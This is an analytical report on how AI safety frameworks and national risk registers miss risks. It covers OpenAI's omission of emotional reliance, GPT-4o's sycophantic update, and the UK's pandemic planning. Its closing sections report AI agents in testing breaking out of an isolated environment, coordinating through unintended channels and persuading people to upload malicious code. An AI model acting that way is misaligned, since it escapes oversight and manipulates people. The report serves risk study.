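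The 2026 amendments contain one open-ended entry, in a list of codes describing which AI systems an independent testing body is qualified to assess. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This is fairly harmless as law, since a company breaks no rule when its system falls under the code, and the Commission can add more specific codes later. But the code gives a testing body little idea of which skills it needs, and AI agents are already common enough to need their own code.

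The ban on sexual images is less certain than a list of forbidden apps would be. A company that sells a general image generator must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and what counts as adequate will change as the safeguards and the ways around them improve. Legislators accepted this uncertainty for one well-documented harm, after describing at length what the ban does not cover. They would have found this much harder for harms that nobody had yet described.

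## AI companies' safety frameworks and emotional reliance on chatbots

The companies that build the most capable AI models also keep lists of threats, which they can change without legislative approval. These lists are part of safety frameworks, policies that commit a company to test new models for a few very dangerous abilities and to hold back a model that has them until it has adequate safeguards. Companies wrote the frameworks with catastrophes in mind, such as an engineered pandemic. But a framework is often the only list that can formally block a release, so a company needs another rule to block one over a harm the framework leaves out. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had no such rule for emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on a chatbot for comfort or company in ways that can harm them.

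### Categories, thresholds and safeguards

Most frameworks cover two to four categories of risk, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each category, the company sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. It also describes, with varying precision, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches the threshold.

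OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In the first category, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one with laboratory tools and no human help. OpenAI would then halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, senior leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

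These rules have disrupted model development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this finding and to a security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

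The framework had described such a model sixteen months earlier as one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra's rating does not fully count as a successful prediction, because it concerns an ability rather than a harm. The Hugging Face incident also explains some of the response. Still, the entry was specific enough that OpenAI acted on it.

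### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI treats a capability as a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, each of which excludes some kind of harm by design.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Harms whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Effects that develop over months of use |
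| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Smaller harms, however likely |
| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost or for that attacker | Old harms that AI makes somewhat worse |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Damage that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Slow harms that someone could still correct |

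Each criterion is reasonable, but a risk has to meet all five. Suppose each wrongly rejects one in ten of the risks that deserve tracking, and that these mistakes are independent. Only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the deserving risks would get through. (The real loss would probably be smaller than 41 percent, because the mistakes overlap. A harm that is hard to measure often lacks a clear causal path too.)

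The second criterion can also keep untracked risks untracked. Companies build tests mainly for the risks they track, so an untracked risk may stay unmeasurable because nobody is assigned to measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI had a partial remedy in its Research Categories, a second list of capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but didn't yet meet the criteria. It committed to developing threat models and tests for these capabilities. The list included nuclear and radiological weapons, a risk that was hard to measure because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

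Emotional reliance could meet the severity criterion. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that spring. If a chatbot's behavior gravely harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 5,000 people, which is within OpenAI's "thousands". But the harm would build up over months, during which the company could change the model, so it would probably fail the last criterion. It might also fail "net new", because people were growing attached to simpler chatbots before 2021. A careful analyst could therefore have considered emotional reliance, applied the rules correctly and left it out.

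OpenAI also divides the framework's safeguards mainly into those against malicious users and those against misaligned models, meaning models that cause severe harm of their own accord. Emotional reliance may fit neither category, because a lonely person who becomes attached to a chatbot is not malicious and the chatbot may be doing what its training rewarded. The security practitioners who ranked misinformation low on the OWASP list may have had the same difficulty with harms that lack an attacker.

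### Persuasion leaves the list and partly returns

An earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion, but the April 15, 2025 version removed it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI's two reasons for leaving out persuasion were that many of the problems it poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks do not fit the criteria. It did not say which criterion they fail, though its reference to the definition of severe harm suggests the third. The first reason is weaker. Pandemics also need societal solutions, and OpenAI promises in the same document to contribute to pandemic preparedness, but it still tests its models for biological risks. Knowing how persuasive a model is before its release would be useful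 to the legislators OpenAI expects to help solve the problem.

OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. It also said it was still studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. The framework mentions emotional well-being only in the paragraph explaining what OpenAI would handle elsewhere, and its list of Research Categories includes neither persuasion nor emotional well-being.

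Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet Californian and EU requirements. Harmful manipulation is one of the document's four categories, as in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three. For manipulation, it calls its approach "exploratory", sets no graded tiers and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework still does not list manipulation.

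Neither list includes emotional reliance. The newer document's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But these must result from a single incident, so deaths that happen one at a time in different homes would not qualify, however many there were.

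### GPT-4o and the update of April 2025

Researchers had described emotional reliance years before it became a public controversy. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues, whose taxonomy the MIT repository later adapted, warned that people might place too much trust in a chatbot that seemed human. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's safety testing released in August 2024, included a section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance". TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* quotes OpenAI's observation that some early testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, including one who wrote, "This is our last day together."

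OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) also included a scorecard for the risks that the company tracked, and stated that OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The card described emotional reliance as a risk but did not include it among the scored categories, so the release rule did not apply to it.

On April 25, 2025, ten days after revising its safety framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

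The sycophancy seems to have resulted from several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update got through all four kinds of check that OpenAI ran before a release. The model did well on automated tests of its abilities and behavior. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception served mainly to track progress. In hands-on testing, some experts felt that the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, and they liked it.

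This last test was very unlikely to catch the problem. People who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly in a trial, just as they do in the ratings used to train it, so the fault raised the model's score. Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. If a model gravely harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90 percent chance of including no harmed users (0.99999 to the power of 10,000).

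OpenAI chose favorable numbers over the unease of a few testers, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call". Its published rules for how models should behave discouraged sycophancy, but it had no launch test for it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process for approving a release.

By the definition used here, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework omitted emotional reliance. Better brainstorming would not have fixed this, because the company had already publicly named the risk. It lacked a connection between the people who understood the risk and the people who could hold back a model.

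Keeping persuasion on the list would not have made much difference either, though the timing might suggest otherwise. OpenAI's description of that category mostly concerned politics and influence operations, and a model can flatter someone into a bad decision without changing their political views. Changes in how people used ChatGPT probably mattered more. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using it for deeply personal advice to an extent the company had not seen even a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

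### Lawsuits and usage figures

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

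Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot explain his death. If his parents' allegations are true, the version that OpenAI considered normal was already dangerous, and withdrawing the update did not remove that danger.

OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale of the problem on October 27, 2025. It estimated that in a typical week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

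These figures make it hard to dismiss the subject as too small for a release test. If ChatGPT's answers made matters gravely worse for even one in 200 of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning, that would be 6,000 people. But the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of the 1.2 million may have received useful help. Measuring the chatbot's effect would require comparing similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

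### The tests added since

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and users liked the model. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

In October, about fourteen months after an earlier system card described the risk of emotional reliance, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for it and for mental health emergencies. OpenAI said it would include both in its standard safety testing for future models. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent.

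A test on the standard list is harder to overlook than a research project, but it stops a release only if someone has set a minimum acceptable result. A year later, in October 2026, outside testers were still unsatisfied. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers dated three weeks later.

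### Twelve frameworks compared

OpenAI was not unusually careless about its list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent, and OpenAI ranked second with 33 percent, behind Anthropic with 34. Four of the criteria concern omissions: whether a framework covers the risks known from the literature, whether it justifies leaving some out, and whether the company commits to looking for unknown risks before and after release.

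| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Looks for unknown risks before release | Looks for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
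| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Five of the twelve companies scored zero for justifying what they leave out. OpenAI scored highest because it published its criteria, but it lost marks for not explaining how excluded categories, such as persuasion, fail to meet them. Cohere said it excluded the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because studies of these risks are not yet methodologically mature. This is candid, but if every company waited for mature studies before listing a risk, few would have a reason to pay for those studies.

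OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria. Borrowing criteria is sensible, but it also copies their exclusions, as happens with copied model cards. If several companies require harms to be sudden or irremediable, slow harms will be missing from all their lists, and each company can point out that its competitors don't track them either.

Of the four criteria, looking for new risks after release is the most relevant to emotional reliance, since OpenAI learned from ordinary use how many people wanted personal advice. Meta scored well on this criterion because it describes workshops for finding new threats and is willing to add entirely new kinds of risk. However, its process has a high threshold, since it begins only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario.

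OpenAI's commitment to look for new risks used to be stronger. The first version of its framework, from 2023, included a dedicated workstream for finding "unknown unknowns" and adding them to the list. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises only to review the categories periodically and when it learns something significant. The old workstream might have found other risks, but it wasn't needed to find emotional reliance, which was already known.

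The scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI scored 10 percent for finding new risks after release, yet it noticed the sycophantic update within two days. Anthropic published research on open-ended testing in 2022 but got no credit, because the practice was not in its framework. Some scores are also debatable. The scorers praised both OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria, then gave one 50 percent and the other 10 percent for justifying exclusions. (SaferAI, the organization that did the scoring, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.)

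Companies have revised some of these documents since they were scored. The scorers used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own initiative, and the company published a long explanation. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was the only framework of the twelve to cover all four usual categories, including manipulation, but it defined several dangerous abilities less precisely than the previous version. A framework can therefore cover more categories while giving safety staff less to act on.

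### The case for a narrow framework

OpenAI argues that it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms in other ways. The argument is serious because each tracked category needs a threat model, tests for every major release and safeguards ready in advance, and few people can do this work.

A long list would also produce more false alarms. Suppose the test for each category wrongly flags 5 percent of releases, independently of the others. At least one test would then wrongly flag about 14 percent of releases with three categories, and 79 percent with thirty. Leaders who saw an alarm at most launches would get used to overriding them. When OpenAI put its largest training run on hold in 2026, it helped that such warnings were rare.

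The two kinds of harm also call for different responses. OpenAI could withdraw a sycophantic model in a day, and most of its users were probably no worse off. Nobody can withdraw a pandemic. It makes sense to demand near certainty before release where a mistake would be permanent, and to rely more on monitoring and quick correction where it would not. (For the few people who are gravely harmed before the correction, of course, the mistake is permanent.)

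But this defense only works if the other policies can also stop a release. In April 2025 they could not do so reliably. OpenAI concluded that its review of general model behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. Its promise to let behavior problems block a launch is the right kind of remedy, because it keeps the framework narrow and adds a separate check for the harm the framework excludes.

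That gate is still weaker than the framework's because OpenAI promised it only in a blog post, without thresholds or a named group to review the results. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Those fines don't apply to promises made only in a blog post. Even a formal framework depends on the people who run it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report, which OpenAI denies, that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026.

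A company could keep its framework short and also publish a list of the harms it considered and left out. For each harm, the list would give the criterion it fails, the test that covers it instead, and the person who can delay a release if the result is bad. OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion already does some of this by pointing to other policies. If OpenAI had tried to write such an entry for emotional reliance in April 2025, it would have had no test to list and no person to name who could delay a release over the result.

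## How risk registers missed the coronavirus pandemic, and where they place AI

OpenAI had publicly described emotional reliance but kept it off the list of risks that could stop a release. Britain's government, by contrast, had a pandemic on its most important risk list for years before 2020, with a projected death toll higher than Covid-19 went on to cause there. It was still unprepared because the entry described influenza. The government also lists AI, but as a slow, long-term problem, so a sudden emergency caused by AI could leave planners similarly unprepared.

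The government keeps a classified assessment of the emergencies that could strike the country and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The classified document was called the National Risk Assessment until 2019, when it became the National Security Risk Assessment. Emergency services, councils and health providers use these documents to plan for their own areas, so a risk missing from the national list tends to be missing from local lists too.

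### One scenario for a whole hazard

Officials group similar risks and write only one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group, the worst version they consider plausible. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, the scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telephones out for several weeks. A council that is ready for this is probably ready for a smaller flood too. The method saves a lot of work when the emergencies in a group differ mainly in size, but is much less reliable when they call for different responses.

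To enter the register, a scenario had to be likely enough and had to represent the consequences of its whole group. According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials in 2014 and 2016 excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, and in 2019 they excluded anything below 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu had already warned that readers might mistake a representative scenario for a prediction.

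The assessments' two scenarios for infectious diseases in humans were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a newly emerging disease, which officials assumed would stay small.

| Edition | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
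| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

More than 200,000 people in the UK have died with Covid-19 on their death certificates. That is about a thousand times the toll in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, but about a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario. The second comparison makes the planners look a little better than they should, because they assumed no countermeasures against influenza, while the actual Covid-19 toll came with lockdowns and vaccines. Still, the government had not underestimated how many people a pandemic could kill.

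### Between two entries

The scenarios differed in size and in their assumptions about the response. In 2019 officials assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and isolating the people a patient has met) would control an emerging disease. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. Neither scenario covered a disease that spread nationwide and also required contact tracing on a huge scale.

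The influenza entry partly matched the coronavirus pandemic, judged by what it would have led readers to do differently. A hospital manager who took it seriously would have planned for absent staff and full wards, and those plans would have been useful in 2020. But the scenario was missing for anyone whose job was to stop the disease from spreading. The entry would have given the manager no reason to ask for mass testing, and a minister no reason to work out the rules for a quarantine.

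The health department based its figures for an emerging disease only on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which was also caused by a coronavirus. It did so even though the expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that another such event was likely, but that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. Hallett judges the reliance on SARS alone a significant error, because it led planners to expect a disease that could not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

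An invented example shows how easily that assumption could fail. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, and contact tracing limits each patient to infecting 0.8 others on average. The outbreak dies out after about 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 cases. Now suppose the virus is 50% more infectious, so that each patient infects 1.2 others despite the same tracing. The fiftieth round of infection alone would have 100 × 1.2⁵⁰ cases, or about 910,000. Changing this one number in the SARS scenario would have turned it into a coronavirus pandemic scenario.

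The emerging disease entries in the assessments from 2008 to 2019 also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, one health agency provided only an interim plan dated December 2003, and another provided only an internal document on MERS, a related disease. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

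### The five flaws

Hallett found five major flaws in the way Britain assessed such risks. The last column of this table lists related changes the government had made or announced by July 2026.

| Flaw | Consequence | Related change |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, influenza, stood for every pandemic | Nobody prepared separately for another disease on that scale | A more general pandemic scenario, from 2022 |
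| Planners dealt with the impact of a disease instead of preventing its spread | They treated mass illness and death as inevitable | A pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion of health protection measures |
| Assessors gave too little thought to knock-on effects, including those of the response | They did not foresee how an emergency could spiral | Eight linked scenarios in the 2026 register |
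| Assessors neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people | They overlooked the effects of poverty and poor health | A separate analysis of long-term risks, and an expert panel on vulnerability |
| The assessment had little connection to strategy | Testing, tracing and isolation got too little attention | A £1.83 billion network of biosecurity centres |

The government was told about the second flaw long before the pandemic. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then its chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well to plan how to handle emergencies and recover from them, but less consistently to decide how to prevent them. He raised the matter twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record", but, as at OpenAI, the people who understood the problem lacked the power to change the list.

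Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely adopted the UK government's risk assessments, including their flaws. Scotland's version mostly replaced the UK's population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government had no national register, only one for risks to its own work, and in 2019 this did not mention pandemic influenza. Officials had tried to cover every kind of civil emergency with a catch-all entry, "disruption event". Northern Ireland's health department recorded in 2018/2019 that poor planning might leave it unable to respond to an emergency. It took too little action on the warning, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

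### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Hallett found that a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable, because SARS and MERS had both appeared within the previous twenty years. She considered its absence from the assessments a fundamental error. She rejected the description of the pandemic as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it, which several government departments and a former health secretary, Matt Hancock, had given to the Inquiry.

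An inquiry held after a disaster can be biased by hindsight, but the evidence here predates the pandemic. The expert committee gave its warning in 2013, and in 2018 the World Health Organization put SARS, MERS and "disease X", its name for a disease not yet identified, on a list of research priorities. Hallett acknowledged that experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest danger of this kind, as it still is. She thought it rational to include both existing scenarios, but objected to including only those two.

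Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, gave the best defense. She argued that no government can plan for everything, so it should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. Her unit also lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Both points are reasonable, but they justify planning for a few scenarios rather than only one. Planners could choose each new scenario to test a capability the others do not require. A third kind of flu would have added little, but a severe disease that required mass contact tracing would have shown that the government lacked that capability.

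The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment for the government in 2021, advised against prioritising risks mainly by likelihood, since it is often so hard to estimate, and the Inquiry agreed. This is good advice for comparing risks already on a list, but it helps less in deciding what to add, because there are countless unlikely catastrophes and planners need some way to choose among them.

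### What the government changed

The Inquiry's ten recommendations included assessing a wider range of scenarios, holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, using outsiders to challenge official thinking, and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. The government responded formally in January 2025 and held a national exercise, Pegasus, that autumn.

The government had started revising the register earlier. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) notes that the 2023 edition contained 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, because the government published many that it had previously kept secret. The 2026 edition has 95, counting the linked scenarios. Its pandemic entry is for an unknown disease instead of influenza. The government rates the impact as "catastrophic" and the chance of it happening within five years as 5 to 25 percent.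 UKHSA, the national health security agency, has published its own assessment, with scenarios under seven themes. One scenario is a novel coronavirus pandemic.

This corrects the most obvious omission, but the new entry is still a single reasonable worst case, and it still assumes that half the population falls ill, as the influenza scenario did in 2014. The guide warns that the true figure could be higher or lower. Its examples of preparation include planning for absent staff, helping with vaccination and caring for patients. These are sensible, but apart from vaccination they mostly concern coping with a disease that has already spread, which was Hallett's second complaint.

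### The World Economic Forum's survey

British officials write scenarios and estimate how likely each one is, whereas the World Economic Forum surveys experts and leaders from business, government, universities and charities. It runs the survey every autumn and publishes the results the following January in its *Global Risks Report*. For the 2020 and 2021 editions, respondents scored each listed risk for its likelihood and its impact over the next ten years. For later editions they have scored severity, and since 2023 they have done so over both two years and ten years.

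| Edition | Infectious disease | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10th for impact, outside the top ten for likelihood | No separate entry |
| 2021 | 1st for impact, 4th for likelihood | No separate entry |
| 2022 | 6th for severity over ten years | No separate entry |
| 2023 | Outside the top ten over two and ten years | No separate entry |
| 2024 | Outside the top ten over two and ten years | 29th over two years, 6th over ten |
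| 2025 | Outside the top ten over two and ten years | 31st over two years, 6th over ten |
| 2026 | Outside the top ten over two and ten years | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |

Respondents for the 2020 edition answered in the autumn of 2019, a few weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. The Forum had listed "infectious diseases" as a hazard, and respondents thought the impact could be large, but they did not think it especially likely. In this report's terms, this was a failure of rating. The entry was also hardly useful as a warning, because the category was too broad for anyone to learn from it whether to stock flu medicine or train contact tracers.

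Much of the rise to first place a year later was justified, because a pandemic was in progress and anyone asked about the next ten years had to count the damage it would still do. The rest may have been salience, the tendency to worry about whatever comes easily to mind.

The fall is harder to justify. By 2023 infectious disease had left the Forum respondents' top ten over both periods, although the danger of a new pandemic had not obviously shrunk. Britain's planners kept pandemics near the top of their register. That year they put the chance of another one within five years at 5 to 25 percent, according to CIR Magazine's *UK government publishes National Risk Register*, and the register gives the same range now. If the same range applied to the following five years, the chance over ten years would be between 1 − 0.95² and 1 − 0.75², or roughly 10 to 44 percent.

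Salience is a likely explanation, but the ranks alone don't prove it. The Forum changed its questions between 2021 and 2023. A rank also depends on the other risks on the list. Russia invaded Ukraine and prices rose sharply in the meantime, so infectious disease could have fallen in the ranking even if everyone feared it as much as before. Comparing average scores from respondents who answered the same question each year would be a better test.

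The Forum's survey grouped AI with other new technologies until 2024, when it gave AI its own entry. AI's long-term rank in 2026 is 25 places above its two-year rank, so respondents evidently see it as a severe problem for the 2030s and a minor one for the next two years. The two-year rank understates their concern about AI, because they scored misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, and AI contributes to both. IIRSM's *Turbulence ahead* (2026) reports that when the Forum asked which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, the top five were economic confrontation between states, armed conflict between states, extreme weather, polarization and misinformation.

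### AI as a chronic risk

Britain's government also treats AI mainly as a long-term problem. It separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The 2023 register placed AI among the chronic risks. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, was then setting up a new process for assessing them.

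The result was the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It identifies 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and resistance to antibiotics, and analyzes all but one, end-to-end encryption, which was still under review. Officials did not score these risks for likelihood and impact, because they considered such scores less useful for problems that are already under way and affect many systems at once. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how each chronic risk could make others worse.

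The AI entry covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, disinformation, images of child abuse, and attackers who insert harmful data into a model's training. A diagram links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both, people use AI to do harm. The entry mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it has no scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators' control.

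In February 2026, a question in Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied that the government kept all entries under review, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department had a separate AI risk register, which included loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include it.

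### AI in the July 2026 edition

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on July 14, 2026. The accompanying guide mainly describes AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance, and as something that makes other risks worse. The main example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and put within reach of less skilled attackers. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it.

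None of the new entries is about AI itself. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) puts their number at seven and connects the new cyber entries with the rapid spread of AI. Between them, the announcement and the guide name these additions:

- cyber attacks on data centers and other data infrastructure, on water systems and on the police
- accidental disruption of data infrastructure
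- "digital resilience failure", modeled on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption of the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas network

(That makes eight, so the government presumably counts two of them as one.) In February, when asked about loss of control, Jarvis cited only the national register's reference to AI as a chronic risk and named no entry for loss of control itself. None of July's additions covers it either. The 2026 edition therefore almost certainly does not list an AI system acting beyond anyone's control as an acute risk.

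That summer brought several small examples of what such an entry might describe. In September the minister for AI told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions while carrying out assigned tasks during testing or development. One exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some agents tried to persuade people to act for them, for instance to upload malicious code.

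### A sudden emergency from a chronic risk

A larger incident of this kind would be acute by the government's definition, since it would start suddenly and need an emergency response. But its cause is on the chronic list, which contains no emergencies. A planner looking for it among the acute risks would find three kinds of entry that nearly match it.

The cyber attack entries begin with an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which a malicious actor breaks into a water company's controls and installs destructive software. Planning for such an attack means working out who might carry it out and how to deter them. In the summer's incidents, the agents were doing what their operators had asked, but in ways the operators had not foreseen, so there was no attacker to deter.

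The digital resilience failure scenario does not require an attacker, but it is modeled on the 2024 outage, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world. In that outage, engineers could fix the fault and restart the machines. An AI agent that was still running might interfere with the repairs or move to another system, so responders would need to find every copy and cut off its access before restoring anything.

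Finally, entries such as the loss of electricity or water describe consequences that could have many causes. The government deliberately prepares for these consequences whatever the cause, which is useful because a hospital needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent has cut off its power. But stockpiles and generators, like the influenza plans, help people cope with an emergency that is already happening and do not stop it from spreading.

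Even the timetable for assessing risks fits AI badly. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, because these can change quickly, and of all other risks over five. They would presumably use five years for an AI agent acting without a malicious human. Yet Narayan reported that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years (2 to the power of 24/5) and about 4,000-fold in five (2 to the power of 60/5). An estimate averaged over five years would combine systems with very different capabilities.

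A risk can be on both the chronic list and the acute one. Climate change is a chronic risk, and the register has separate acute entries for heatwaves and floods. Likewise, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* could cover AI's gradual effects on jobs and public trust, while the register covers one or two sudden AI emergencies.

### The government's reasons

The government's strongest answer to the charge that it has overlooked loss of control is its separate AI risk register, since someone in the technology department has evidently thought about the subject. A specialist list can also be more detailed than a national one, and officials can revise it faster. In a written answer from March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) adds that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress in AI.

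But Jarvis did not say what scenarios the AI register contained, or whether the emergency planners, businesses and charities that the National Risk Register is meant for could consult it. A water company that plans from the national register would find an attack on its control systems but nothing about an AI agent installed by its own contractor, even if the AI register includes that scenario.

The summer's incidents also partly support waiting. All of them happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and none came close to a national emergency. Narayan said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. A vague entry written in a hurry, such as "AI system behaves unexpectedly", would have been no more useful than the Welsh "disruption event".

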